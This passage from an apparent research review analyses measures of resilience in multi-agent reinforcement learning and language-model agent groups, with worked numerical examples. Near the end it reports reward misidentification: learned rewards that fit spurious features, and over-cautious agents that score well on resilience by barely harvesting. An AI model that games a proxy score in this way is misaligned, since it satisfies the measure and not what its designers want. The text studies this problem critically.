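Another experiment used Coop-Mining, where five miners can dig iron alone for 100 dollars a unit, or dig gold worth 800 dollars if two of them strike the ore together. After new walls appeared in the mine, miners that shared the experiences they had most to learn from again kept a larger fraction of their payoff than miners that did not share experiences.

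### Learning after the change

Abu and colleagues state that the agents in these experiments kept training after the environment changed. The retained fraction therefore depends on both how well the old policy works in the new environment and how fast the agents learn a new one. The trained agents in the orchard experiments of Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues had fixed policies, so their scores reflect only how well the existing policy works after the change.

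When an agent broadcasts a surprising experience, the other agents add it to their training examples, so the group has more data about the new map. These messages would not affect the agents' behaviour if they had stopped learning. Agents see the symbols, however, while choosing their next move, so the symbols could in principle help even without further learning.

Shraga and colleagues also average payoff "throughout training" before and after the change. If this includes the early episodes, when the agents barely know the game, slow learners can appear more resilient than they are. Suppose one group reaches a payoff of 100 almost immediately, while another improves steadily from 0 to 100 during training. Their averages before the change are 100 and 50. If both then average 40 in the changed environment, the quick learners have a retained fraction of 0.4 and the slow learners 0.8.

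The averaging period may partly explain why the values changed so much between versions of the work. For silent groups in Cleanup at size 200, Abu and colleagues reported a retained fraction of 0.59, compared with 0.06 in 2025. In Harvest, the figures were 0.65 and 0.25. The 2021 experiments measured payoff over a period long enough for it to stabilise, so their results probably reflected more of the agents' eventual adaptation. Communication is an advantage in both versions, but the measured level of resilience depends heavily on how one runs the test.

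The 2021 version also included a control, missing from the later one, in which some taxis broadcast random experiences instead of surprising ones. After changes of size 150, these taxis kept 0.24 of their payoff, compared with 0.45 for silent taxis and 0.55 for taxis that shared surprising experiences. So communication alone is not enough, and sharing unhelpful information may be worse than sharing nothing.

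### A group that does nothing

Shraga and colleagues point out a serious problem with their measure. A group whose members do nothing earns about the same before and after a change, so it looks highly resilient. If its payoff is exactly zero, it satisfies the definition however large $C_K$ is. Abu and colleagues therefore advise reading the retained fraction together with payoff.

Dividing by the best attainable payoff does not solve this, because a group that always earns 5 per cent of the optimum still has a ratio of 0.05/0.05, or 1. The division can even make the problem worse. The table below shows three invented groups when a change cuts the best attainable payoff from 100 to 50.

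| | Payoff before and after | Retained fraction | Relative to optimum (2025) | Share of new optimum (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled group that adapts | 80, then 40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Skilled group that adapts badly | 80, then 20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Idle group | 5, then 5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.10 |

The idle group earns the same in both environments while the optimum falls, so its share of the optimum doubles. This makes it look twice as resilient as the group that adapted perfectly.

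The last column uses a different definition, from the appendix of the 2021 version. It divides the payoff after the change by the best payoff attainable at that point. This does show that the idle group performs poorly. But because it ignores the original payoff, it no longer measures how much of that payoff a group has kept. A group that always earns 60 per cent of the optimum would score 0.6 even if the change did it no harm.

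The retained fraction is also misleading when payoffs are negative. Taxis in Multi-Taxi receive a small penalty for every step, so a fleet that stays parked ends with a negative payoff. If that payoff is −100 both before and after a change, the retained fraction is 1. If it falls from −100 to −200, the fraction is 2, although the fleet did worse. The measure makes sense only when payoffs are positive and zero means something like "no benefit".

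The same weakness affects a measure for language-model agents. Zhou and colleagues study teams that answer a question over several rounds of discussion. In every round, each agent has a probability $p$, the error rate, of giving a random answer. If $F(p)$ is the team's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

$$R = \frac{1}{F(0)}\int_0^1 F(p)\,dp$$

$R$ is the average accuracy over all error rates, divided by the accuracy without errors. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from six error rates between 0 and 1. For a hypothetical team with accuracies of 80, 78, 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent, $R$ is 0.68. Averaging over error rates avoids picking one size of disturbance, whereas $C_K$ needs a separate value for each $K$. But a team that guesses at random has the same low accuracy at every error rate, so its $R$ is 1.

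In experiments on judging chess moves, larger teams with more links between agents had higher resilience. Because $R$ is a ratio, this result is most useful alongside the accuracies themselves, which were also well above a single agent's at most error rates.

### Payoff from a disturbed state

Li and colleagues use a measure that an idle group cannot exploit. Their resilience test starts once the disturbance has ended, and they count what the agents earn from then on. If $s_u$ is the state that disturbance $u$ leaves behind, and $r_k$ is the group's reward $k$ steps later, the resilience of a policy $\pi$ is

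$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k \;\middle|\; s_0 = s_u\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The formula averages over disturbances, the states they lead to, and chance events afterwards. It does not compare the result with the group's ordinary payoff. An idle group earns little from a disturbed state, so it scores badly.

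The discount factor can matter a great deal when a resource regrows. In the example at the start of the report, Group A eats its last six apples after the shock, while Group B collects 10 apples in the first 100 steps and 180 in the remaining 300. The next table assumes that Group A picks one apple per step and that Group B harvests at a constant rate within each period.

| Discount factor | 1 (no discounting) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
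|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, discounted apples after the shock | 6 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Group B, discounted apples after the shock | 190 | 27.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, Li and colleagues' default for training, Group B scores well above Group A. At 0.95, Group A scores higher because Group B recovers too late for the recovery to count for much. A measure with steep discounting would give a better score to Group A, which killed its trees. The reported results appear to use total episode rewards, which avoids this problem.

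Each group starts its recovery from a state it reached in its own disturbed run. A group that resisted the disturbance well may start from an easier position, and its score would then partly reflect robustness. Starting every group from the same set of disturbed states would isolate recovery but would ignore any benefit from having prepared.

A disturbed state is not always a disadvantage, either. In one test, two simulated drones had to reach a shared goal and hover there. They managed this from their usual starting points, even with extra obstacles. In the recovery test they started much closer to the goal, yet one accelerated too hard and overshot, and both then struggled to settle. Li and colleagues explain that the situation resembled ones from training but required a slightly different response, which the drones' policy could not distinguish. (The headings above this example and its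 counterpart in the appendix seem to have changed places.)

### The 82,620 experiments

Li and colleagues tested this measure on 18 tasks in four simulated settings: pairs of robot hands, swarms of drones, road traffic, and voltage control in power networks. All agents in a task share a single reward, so these are not social dilemmas. Li and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the group's performance without disturbances.

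The study used 13 kinds of disturbance. Six affected what the agents observed, six affected their actions, and one changed the environment, for example by altering the size of obstacles. For both observations and actions, the errors were random, chosen to do the most harm at that moment, or produced by an opponent trained to cause lasting damage. Each of these three types was applied either as a small disturbance to every agent or as a larger one to a single agent.

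Li and colleagues first trained agents with default settings, then varied one setting at a time, such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each experience changes the policy. They counted 34 versions of the agents and trained each with five random seeds on all 18 tasks. By this count, there were 5 × 34 × 18 = 3,060 trained groups. They evaluated each group 27 times: once without disturbances, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience. That makes 3,060 × 27 = 82,620 evaluations, which is what "experiments" means here.

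#### Ordinary performance and resilience

Groups that performed well without disturbances also tended to be resilient, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more damaging. For each disturbance, Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between ordinary performance and resilience, and found that it was strongly related to the loss of performance the disturbance caused ($r = 0.76$). They conclude that improving ordinary performance is enough to deal with mild disturbances but that severe ones require dedicated methods.

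The strong correlation under mild disturbances comes partly from how the measure is defined. If a disturbance hardly changes the state, payoff from the disturbed state is almost the same as ordinary payoff. The comparison also includes some versions with poor settings, which raises the correlation because agents that never learned the task do badly with or without a disturbance.

The weaker link under severe disturbances is more informative, but it could arise because nearly every group ends up with very little payoff. The remaining differences between groups would then be small and mostly random, so they couldn't correlate strongly with anything. Determining whether good groups really lose their advantage would require knowing how much payoffs still varied between groups after severe disturbances, and whether the same groups did well in repeated tests.

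#### Different disturbances

Resilience to one kind of disturbance was a weak predictor of resilience to another. Resilience was less correlated between disturbances to observations, actions and the environment than between disturbances of the same type. It was also less correlated between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents. The statistical tests show only that the correlations differ, not that they are zero, though Li and colleagues describe these categories as "uncorrelated" in places.

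The training algorithm also affected which disturbances agents handled best. Agents trained with MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while those trained with MAPPO or HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because MADDPG adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, which gets them used to actions going wrong. The algorithms did not differ significantly in overall resilience, so an average over all 13 disturbances would have hidden these strengths and weaknesses. Similarly, in the orchard experiments, GPT-4 agents did worse than trained agents after losing apples but better after an intrusion by greedy bots.

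#### Gains from better settings

Choosing the best settings for each task improved ordinary performance by 52.60 per cent on average, robustness by 34.78 per cent and resilience by 60.34 per cent. In half of the tasks, the choice of settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Some common practices were harmful. For example, having all agents use the same neural network usually reduced performance, although it helped in traffic control, where agents have similar roles.

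These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Li and colleagues chose the settings with the best combined results for ordinary performance, robustness and resilience, then reported the improvement in those same measures, so some settings will have been chosen because of lucky results. Their early-stopping rule, which saves the best version of the agents seen during training, also selects partly on resilience, though it raised resilience by only 2.48 per cent on average. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because applying the chosen settings to ERNIE, a separate method for training robust agents, raised ordinary performance by 89.43 per cent and resilience by 82.96 per cent.

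It is also unclear how much the agents improved at recovering, because payoff from a disturbed state rises whenever agents get better at the task in general. In the main test, ordinary performance rose by a factor of 1.53 and resilience by a factor of 1.60, so the ratio of resilience to ordinary performance rose by only about 5 per cent. With ERNIE, this ratio fell by about 3 per cent. These ratios are only a rough guide because they use averages over very different tasks, but they suggest that most of the gain in resilience came from better play overall.

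### Opposite rankings

Suppose Group F earns 100 before a shock and 60 after it, while Group G earns 50 before and 45 after.

| | Group F | Group G |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff before the shock | 100 | 50 |
| Payoff after the shock | 60 | 45 |
| Retained fraction | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Group G retains a larger fraction of its payoff, but Group F still has the higher payoff after the shock because it started higher. The ranking therefore depends on whether each group's payoff after the shock is divided by its own earlier payoff or by a reference shared by both groups. Group F is probably the better choice to run a power network through a storm, since it delivers more even at its worst. The retained fraction is the better measure of how sensitive each group's way of working is to shocks.

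This disagreement is milder in the Multi-Taxi results of Shraga and colleagues. Multiplying each group's original payoff by the fraction it retained gives its approximate payoff after changes of size 200.

| | Payoff before | Retained fraction | Approximate payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising experiences | 221 | 0.35 | 77 |
| Symbols, group's surprise | 198 | 0.34 | 67 |
| Social influence | 149 | 0.38 | 57 |
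| Symbols, own surprise | 140 | 0.38 | 53 |
| No communication | 141 | 0.27 | 38 |

Among the four communicating groups, the two with the highest retained fractions earn the least after the change. The retained fractions are too close to rank these groups confidently, but the payoffs differ more. Publishing only the retained fraction would therefore leave out the larger difference, which is in payoff.

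The two measures agree for Groups A and B in the orchard. After the shock, Group A picked at about 2 per cent of its earlier rate and Group B at 79 per cent, and Group B also collected far more apples. Both measures distinguish two groups with the same collective payoff, and neither requires counting trees.

The measures also suit different kinds of events. In Shraga and colleagues' experiments, the walls stay in place, so the group has to adapt to a new environment and may never be able to earn as much as before. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the disturbance ends, and the old policy may work again once the agents return to a familiar state. A sudden loss of apples is closer to this temporary disturbance, while a greedy newcomer who never leaves is closer to the walls.

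Neither measure tracks how the group recovers over time. Like the cooperative-resilience score, both can give the same result for a group that recovers completely and one that settles at a lower level.

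## Measures of the time to recovery or breakdown

Engineers who maintain computer networks and power plants often measure a recovery by how long it takes. They time each repair and how long the system runs before it next fails. Researchers have recently applied this idea to teams of language-model agents, household robots and groups that share a resource. Times are easier to compare across systems than payoffs or counts of apples. But someone has to decide when a recovery is complete, and several of these measures would work just as well for a single agent.

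### Mean time to recovery

*MTTR-A* (Barak Or, 2025) adapts the engineering measure "mean time to recovery" to teams of language-model agents. It defines a fault as a loss of coherence, in which the team's reasoning drifts off course or its members' memories stop matching. The software can keep running during such a fault, so checking that it is running does not reveal the problem. MTTR-A is the average time from when the system detects a fault to when its reasoning is coherent again.

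A second figure, the mean time between faults (MTBF), is the average stable period from the end of one recovery to the next fault. The normalised recovery ratio (NRR) combines the two:

$$\text{NRR} = 1 - \frac{\text{MTTR-A}}{\text{MTBF}}$$

If a team takes 10 seconds to recover and then runs for 90 seconds before the next fault, the ratio is 1 − 10/90, or 0.89. The team is stable for 90/(90 + 10), or 0.90, of the time. The ratio is never higher than this share, so it is a cautious estimate of it. The estimate is good when faults are rare, but if recoveries last as long as the stable periods, the ratio is 0 even though the team is stable half the time.

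The benchmark simulated 200 runs. In each run, a program searched a collection of news articles for a phrase such as "tool retries and backoff" and scored how similar the best match was. A score below 0.6 counted as a fault, and the simulation added a few faults at random. It then chose one of four remedies at random, with weighted probabilities.

| Remedy | Runs | Median recovery time |
|---|---|---|
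| Retry the tool | 42 | 4.46 s |
| Make a new plan | 93 | 5.94 s |
| Return to an earlier state | 44 | 6.99 s |
| Ask a person for approval | 21 | 12.22 s |

The delays were simulated too, including the person's, so the benchmark demonstrates how to compute the measure but not how fast real teams recover.

The overall median recovery time was 6.21 seconds and the MTBF was 6.73 seconds, which gives a ratio of 0.077. The paper interprets this as about 8 per cent of running time spent on recovery, but its own formula for uptime gives 6.73/(6.73 + 6.21), or 52 per cent, which leaves 48 per cent for recovery. Recovery may have taken up even more of the time, because the paper's procedure estimates MTBF from the intervals between faults. If these run from the start of one fault to the start of the next, they include the recovery, and the system was stable for only about 8 per cent of the time.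 Both averages have the same spread, 2.14 seconds, which fits this reading.

The formula for uptime also uses the mean recovery time, whereas the benchmark used the median. If each human approval had taken an hour, the median would not have changed, because those 21 runs were already the slowest, but the mean would have risen to more than six minutes.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The definition of MTTR-A starts the clock at detection, but Or's list of the stages that make up the total begins with the time spent detecting the fault. If reasoning goes wrong at noon, the monitor notices a minute later and the repair takes six seconds, the recovery time is 6 seconds counted from detection or 66 seconds counted from the fault. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a study of language models that control industrial equipment, likewise describes the total time as running from the onset of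 the fault "(or detection)".

Measures also differ in what marks the end of recovery. *ResonAct* (2026) counts a failed task as recovered only if the agents then complete it successfully, which is stricter than requiring only a return to coherent reasoning.

An average recovery time is useless if even one run never recovers, because that run's time is infinite. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design that recovers from an anticipated failure in about 10 milliseconds, but finishes with steps missing when several tools fail in an unanticipated combination. The paper calls the recovery time in those cases "effectively infinite". *DART* (2026) avoids infinite values by reporting median times for successful runs only, and it reports the success rate separately.

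Four hypothetical groups show what a recovery time leaves out. Each normally has 10 apples on its trees before a shock. The last column adds up the missing apples over the 100 steps after the shock.

| Group | Apples after the shock | Steps until the stock has risen to a steady level | Steps until it is back to 10 | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 8 for 40 steps, then 10 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
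| I | 1 for 40 steps, then 10 | 40 | 40 | 360 |
| J | 2 for 10 steps, then 5 | 10 | Never | 530 |
| K | 0 from then on | Never | Never | 1,000 |

Groups H and I have the same recovery time, although Group I came close to losing everything. If recovery means reaching a steady level, Group J is the fastest, even though it never regains half its apples.

Group K's orchard died, so the group has no recovery time and is left out of the average, which is 30 steps for the other three. If Group K had recovered after 200 steps, the average would be 72.5, so the average looks better when the orchard dies than when it recovers slowly. Reporting the share of groups that recovered would correct this, but distinguishing H from I requires a measure of depth, such as the area-based score.

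### The effort of recovery

Two systems can also take equally long to recover while one of them works much harder. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures this effort for simulated robots that carry out household tasks under the control of language models. Its measure of "rebound" is the recovery cost:

$$C_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r}\frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau^{*}_t}\,g_t$$

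The sum runs from the step where the robot departs from the normal course of the task ($t_d$) to the step where it returns to an acceptable one ($t_r$). $\Delta\tau_t/\tau^{*}_t$ is the time each step takes relative to the normal time. The excess effort, $g_t$, combines extra planning, extra movement, and lost progress or added risk, all compared with undisturbed episodes at the same stage of the task. $W$ is the work that would normally remain when the disturbance begins.

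Suppose the robot needs ten steps to recover, each twice as long as normal and with an excess effort of 3. The cost is 10 × 2 × 3/20 = 3 if 20 units of work remain, but 30 if only 2 remain. So the cost depends heavily on when the disturbance happens, even if the robot responds in the same way.

The study covered 400 tasks and ten methods of controlling the robots. Among successful episodes, the average recovery cost was 11.6 without disturbances and 36.3 with them. The cost was above zero even without disturbances because robots also have to recover from their own mistakes.

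### Rising stress

The same study uses "graceful extensibility" for how performance declines as stress increases. The researchers raise the severity of the disturbance, $\lambda$, from 0 to 1. At each level they compare five quantities with minimum standards: progress, completion of the task's conditions, recovery cost, stability and safety. Each comparison gives a ratio that is at least 1 if the robot meets the standard. The margin is the average of the $K$ lowest ratios, minus 1:

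$$M(\lambda) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_{(j)}(\lambda) - 1$$

The stress capacity is the highest $\lambda$ at which the margin is zero or more. It is close to Holling's ecological resilience, since it describes how large a disturbance a system can take.

Whether a robot passes can depend on $K$. With ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 1.5, 2 and 3, the margin is −0.15 if $K$ is 2 and +0.07 if $K$ is 3. The capacity is also a poor measure of how gradually performance declines. A robot that slowly gets worse up to a severity of 0.7 has the same capacity as one that works perfectly until it collapses at 0.7, so the whole curve is needed to tell them apart.

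*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* argues that these measures reveal differences that success rates hide. Six of the ten methods illustrate the point:

| Method | Success rate | Recovery cost | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 57.0% | 38.5 | 0.78 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.85 |
| SMART-LLM | 55.7% | 28.2 | 0.40 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.50 |
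| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.72 |

The first four methods succeed almost equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost is nearly five times CoPAL's. Across all ten methods, success rate has a rank correlation of about 0.4 with recovery cost and about 0.3 with stress capacity. With so few methods, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

Attempts to improve the robots support the same conclusion. Giving the planner hints about how to recover cut the recovery cost from 59.11 to 33.73, but a completion score fell from 0.887 to 0.819. Another change, meant to help under high stress, raised completion from 0.833 to 0.917 but also raised the recovery cost from 36.70 to 99.59.

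A low recovery cost is not necessarily a good sign, since ReAct has the lowest but fails most of its tasks. The formula uses the step at which the robot is back on course, so if the average leaves out episodes without one, ReAct may look efficient because it recovers only from easy disturbances. A low recovery cost also doesn't mean fewer simulation steps overall, since CoPAL used more than Reflexion (4,846 against 4,390).

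### How long a shared resource survives

Survival time comes from a social dilemma, whereas the earlier measures don't require agents whose interests conflict. Recovery cost, for example, applies even to a robot working alone. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the simulation on which Rehm built the fishery with self-made laws. Five language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river, which holds up to 100 units and regrows by the same monthly doubling. Survival time is the number of months, at most twelve, for which the stock stays above 5 units. The survival rate is the share of runs that last all twelve months.

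Most GovSim runs contain no shock, so survival time usually measures whether a group can avoid destroying the resource when nothing disturbs it. In one experiment, however, Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into sustainable habits, then added a greedy newcomer. Survival time averaged 6.6 months, 29 per cent less than the 9.3 months in ordinary groups. The gain per agent fell more, by 47 per cent, from 66.0 to 34.8.

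Survival time does not measure recovery. A fishery that drops to 6 units needs five months without fishing to fill up again, but if the agents wait, its survival time is the same as that of a fishery that stayed full throughout. A group can also survive by fishing too little. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) lists three models whose groups always lasted twelve months, with gains of 66, 74 and 120 per agent out of a maximum of 120.

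Some newer results show the opposite pattern, in which groups harvest similar amounts but their resources last for different lengths of time. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that help agents divide up work without communicating. Their own prompt has each agent infer a division from its assigned role and a description of the situation that all agents share. On average, the resource lasted for 85.2 per cent of the twelve rounds with this prompt and 26.5 per cent with a standard one. In the pasture, agents had almost the same total gain with the new prompt (254) as with its closest competitor (257), but the pasture lasted 8.6 rounds with the new prompt and 6.0 with the competitor.

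The resource can also outlast the agents who depend on it. In Rehm's harshest lake, 20 per cent of the groups without laws lasted all twelve rounds, but at least one agent had starved in all of those runs. Each death reduces the demand for fish, which helps the lake survive. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) instead ends the survival time at the first starvation, which makes survival time a better indicator of the group's welfare.

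*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) combines survival with other measures in a single score. Survival time, survival rate and the avoidance of overuse each count for a quarter of the score, and total gain and equality each count for an eighth. Halving the total gain of an otherwise perfect group would lower its score by only about 6 points out of 100, so the score still depends mainly on survival.

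### The first defection

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, use "cooperative resilience" to mean something else. They study the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

Jung and colleagues record the round in which each player first defects in a game that both players know will last exactly ten rounds. A player who never defects is recorded as 11. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so a selfish player defects. If both players expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning works back to the first round. Jung and colleagues record the first defection because people typically cooperate for a while and defect near the end, and may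 start to defect earlier with experience.

The round of first defection measures how long cooperation lasts as a known end approaches. The game has no shock to recover from, and the measure doesn't reflect what happens after the first defection. A player who defects once, in round 2, and then cooperates for the remaining eight rounds scores 2. A player who cooperates for five rounds and then defects for five scores 6, which is better, even though only the first player returned to cooperation. Averages are also ambiguous, because a mean of 6 could come from players who all first defect in round 6 or from a population in which half defect immediately and half never do.

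In the experiment, five copies of a model played each other in pairs, without knowing whom they were playing. In some groups, a prompt told two of the five to keep cooperating and forgive occasional defections. Among models trained to reason at length, the other three players then cooperated 9 percentage points more often and first defected 0.6 rounds later. Among ordinary instruction-following models, they cooperated 10 points less often and first defected 1.4 rounds earlier.

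Jung and colleagues warn that the first defection is less informative for language models than for people, because models may defect at random early or switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With Llama, for instance, the two cooperators lowered the others' cooperation by 11.5 points but did not change the timing of their first defection. To measure recovery in the same game, one could force a single defection halfway through and count the rounds until both players cooperate again.

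## Training agents to be resilient

In 2026, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used a resilience score, which rates a group after an episode ends, to train groups of agents. Their best agents ate more apples than ordinarily trained ones and were much less likely to strip a tree bare. Gains in the resilience score were less consistent, and some agents with high scores harvested very little.

### From a score to a reward

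The score makes a poor reward for reinforcement learning because it arrives only once, at the end. If two agents play for 1,000 steps, they have to learn which of their 2,000 moves were good from a single number. Sharmin, Camur and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with a simulated freight network in *Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intermodal Freight Routing Under Hurricane Disruption*. They wrote a substitute by hand that rewarded moving each shipment closer to its destination and penalised crowded routes and waiting. They warn that agents that do well on such a substitute will not necessarily do well on the final resilience measure.

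Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues instead learn the substitute from examples, in four steps:

1. Two agents that move at random play 500 episodes of 1,000 steps. At step 500, a shock removes each apple with a fixed probability, but always leaves at least one.
2. The researchers calculate a resilience score for each run and rank the runs.
3. An algorithm looks for a reward function that gives higher totals to higher-ranked runs.
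4. New agents train for 500 episodes with this inferred reward, either alone or combined with a reward for the apples they eat themselves. The researchers call the combination "hybrid".

The orchard is a small version of Commons Harvest, played on an 8 × 8 grid with one tree of sixteen apples in the middle. The agents see the whole grid, unlike in the standard game.

The inferred reward depends only on the current state (the positions of the apples and agents), and a run's total reward is the sum over its steps. The same state therefore earns the same reward before and after a shock. Agents trained with such a reward can learn to keep plenty of apples on the tree, which helps when a shock comes, but they cannot earn extra reward for recovering.

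### Learning from bad examples

The idea of learning good behaviour from agents that move at random comes from Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Earlier methods usually looked for a reward function that made the example behaviour appear nearly optimal, so poor examples led to poor agents. Brown and colleagues looked for a reward function that explains why some examples are better than others. If a clumsy robot moves further forward in its better runs, the algorithm can infer that moving forward is good and train a robot that goes further than any of the examples. On several video games and simulated robots, the new agents often performed more than twice as well as the best example.

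For the robot tasks, though, Brown and colleagues took their examples from successive stages of an agent's training, so the higher-ranked runs generally showed more skill. All 500 orchard runs came from the same random policy, so any differences between them were due to luck. One run may rank above another because more apples grew back by chance, or because neither agent happened to move onto the last one. The ranking can still show which states go with a high score, but it contains no examples of agents deliberately holding back.

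### Two ways to fit the ranking

The researchers tried two objectives for fitting a reward function to the ranking. Both compare runs in pairs. Let $\hat{R}(\tau)$ be the total inferred reward of run $\tau$, and suppose that run $X$ ranks above run $Y$. The margin-based objective, also called hinge loss, requires the total for $X$ to exceed the total for $Y$ by at least a margin $\delta$:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - [\hat{R}(X) - \hat{R}(Y)]\big)$$

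The loss is zero once the gap between two runs reaches a margin. This margin was either 1 for every pair or the difference between the two runs' resilience scores, which required a larger gap for pairs whose scores differed more.

The probabilistic objective uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between the totals into a probability that $X$ is the better run. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

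$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\log \frac{e^{\hat{R}(X)}}{e^{\hat{R}(X)} + e^{\hat{R}(Y)}}$$

As an invented example, suppose run $X$ has a resilience score of 0.9 and an average of 8 apples on the tree, while run $Y$ has a score of 0.7 and an average of 6. The reward function has one adjustable weight, $w$, and a run's total reward is $w$ times its average number of apples. The totals then differ by $8w - 6w = 2w$.

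| Weight $w$ | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the totals | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Loss with a margin of 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loss with a margin of 0.2 (the score difference) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probabilistic loss | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

A negative weight ranks the runs in the wrong order and gives the highest loss. Under both objectives, the algorithm raises $w$ and so learns that apples on the tree are good. The margin-based objective stops raising $w$ when the gap reaches the margin, at a weight of 0.5 or 0.1. The probabilistic loss keeps shrinking as $w$ grows, but more and more slowly, and it never reaches zero.

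In both cases the ranking determines the sign of the weight much better than its size, because ordering runs from best to worst does not give the relative value of an apple left on the tree and an apple eaten. This matters for hybrid agents, whose behaviour depends on that relative value.

With 500 runs there are 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers tried picking pairs at random, picking them by rank, and mixing the two.

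### The six features

The reward function itself took one of three forms. One used six hand-made features:

- the number of apples left in the orchard
- the distance from each agent to its nearest apple (two features)
- the difference between those two distances
- the density of apples around each agent (two features)

The other two forms were a linear function and a neural network, which both used the full state of the grid. The six features contain a lot of human knowledge about the game, so they are the least general option. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suspect that the other forms needed more than 500 runs to work well.

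The version the researchers eventually chose gave large positive weights to being close to apples and having many apples nearby, and a negative weight to differences between the agents' distances from apples. The researchers suggest that the negative weight may have encouraged the agents to take complementary roles, but on its face it only encourages them to be equally close to apples.

These weights reward agents for being near apples. Eating an apple usually lowers the reward because it leaves fewer apples nearby. An agent trained on such a reward alone therefore does best by standing next to a full tree without eating any of its apples.

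Adding a reward of 1 for each apple eaten can make agents eat when apples grow back quickly and wait when they grow back slowly. Suppose the inferred reward gives each agent 0.02 per step for every apple in the orchard. If the tree is nearly full and a picked apple grows back in 20 steps, an agent that eats it loses 0.4 of the inferred reward and gains 1, so it should eat. If the tree is nearly bare and regrowth takes 100 steps, the agent would lose 2, so it should wait. Eating the last apple with 500 steps to go would lose it 10, because the apple never grows back. The inferred reward also weakens the social dilemma. Both agents receive it in full, so the one that picks an apple bears the whole loss instead of a share of it.

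### High scores for eating little

The margin-based objective came in six variants (two margins and three ways to pick pairs) and the probabilistic one in three. With three forms of reward function, this made 27 configurations. In her 2025 talk, Chacón Chamorro reported how often agents ate the last apple under six types of inferred reward:

| Form of the reward function | Margin-based | Probabilistic |
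|---|---|---|
| Six hand-made features | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Linear | 4.2% | 39.5% |
| Neural network | 8.8% | 12.2% |

Random agents ate the last apple in 59.8 per cent of episodes, and agents trained with the ordinary reward of 1 per apple did so in 28.5 per cent. Five of the six inferred rewards made this much rarer, but the sixth, the linear function with the probabilistic objective, made it more common.

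A learned reward can fail like this when it fits the ranking by relying on features that merely accompany good results. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that this happens often. Agents that optimise such a reward move into situations unlike the original examples, where the learned reward is high and the true reward is low. The orchard method seems quite vulnerable to this, since random agents rarely behave like trained ones.

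Several of the probabilistic variants failed in a different way. Their agents got high resilience scores by harvesting very little, which preserved the apples but kept the average reward low. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues therefore looked for a configuration with high resilience, high total reward, few last-apple events and low variance between episodes, rather than choosing the one with the highest resilience score. The hybrid reward with the six features and a margin-based objective did best on these criteria together.

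This failure is more informative about the score than the linear function's failure. The over-cautious agents scored well, so in their case the inferred reward was a good substitute for the score, and the score itself was missing something the researchers cared about. Its weakness is similar to that of the retained fraction, which rates a group that does nothing as highly resilient. Including consumption in the score did not prevent this, possibly because a group that always eats little looks normal when compared with its own undisturbed behaviour.

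Optimising the score alone will probably produce more agents like these, especially with stronger training methods that find such solutions more reliably. It seems safer to make resilience one requirement among several, for example by maximising the harvest among groups whose score stays above a minimum. The four criteria work roughly like this, although the researchers applied them by judgement rather than by a fixed formula.

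### Three kinds of shock

To test the chosen agents on unfamiliar events, the researchers made the episodes five times as long and included three shocks. Apples vanished at step 1,250, regrowth slowed for a while from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random from step 3,750 to step 3,900. Only the first kind of shock had appeared in the ranked runs.

The comparison groups were random agents, ordinary agents and agents trained with QMIX. The ordinary agents used the same training algorithm as the hybrid agents (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which changes a policy in small steps) but were rewarded only for their own apples. QMIX, described in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), trains agents as a team. Each agent has a network that estimates the value of its possible actions, and a "mixing" network combines these estimates into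 one for the whole team. The mixing network is constrained so that raising one agent's estimate never lowers the team's. If each agent picks the action with its highest estimate, the team therefore gets the combination with the highest team estimate.

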